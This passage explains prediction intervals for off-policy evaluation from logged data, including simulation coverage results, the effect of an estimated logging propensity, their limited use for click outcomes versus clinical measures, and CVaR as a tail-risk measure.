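In 1,000 simulations, each with 2,000 logged records and ε = 0.2, an earlier method generally missed more than 20 per cent of outcomes because its model of the reward distribution was wrong. The new intervals usually met the target, and lowering δ from 0.5 to 0.01 made them only moderately longer.

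The simulations use an estimate of π0 from the data, which weakens the guarantee. The share of missed outcomes can then exceed ε by as much as the average absolute error in the importance weights. A wrong propensity therefore makes these intervals less reliable too, and more outcome data cannot correct the error.

A bound on the average tightens as the log grows, but a prediction interval must stay wide enough to cover the natural variation between outcomes. Such an interval is nearly useless for clicks, because an article with a click rate of 0.58 needs one containing both 0 and 1 to cover the outcome 80 per cent of the time. For blood pressure or the response to a drug dose, a doctor can use the interval to see what range to prepare for, but it doesn't limit how severe the outcomes outside it are. A clinic that wants to avoid disasters across all its patients needs a measure such as CVaR,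 which accounts for the size of the worst outcomes as well as their frequency.
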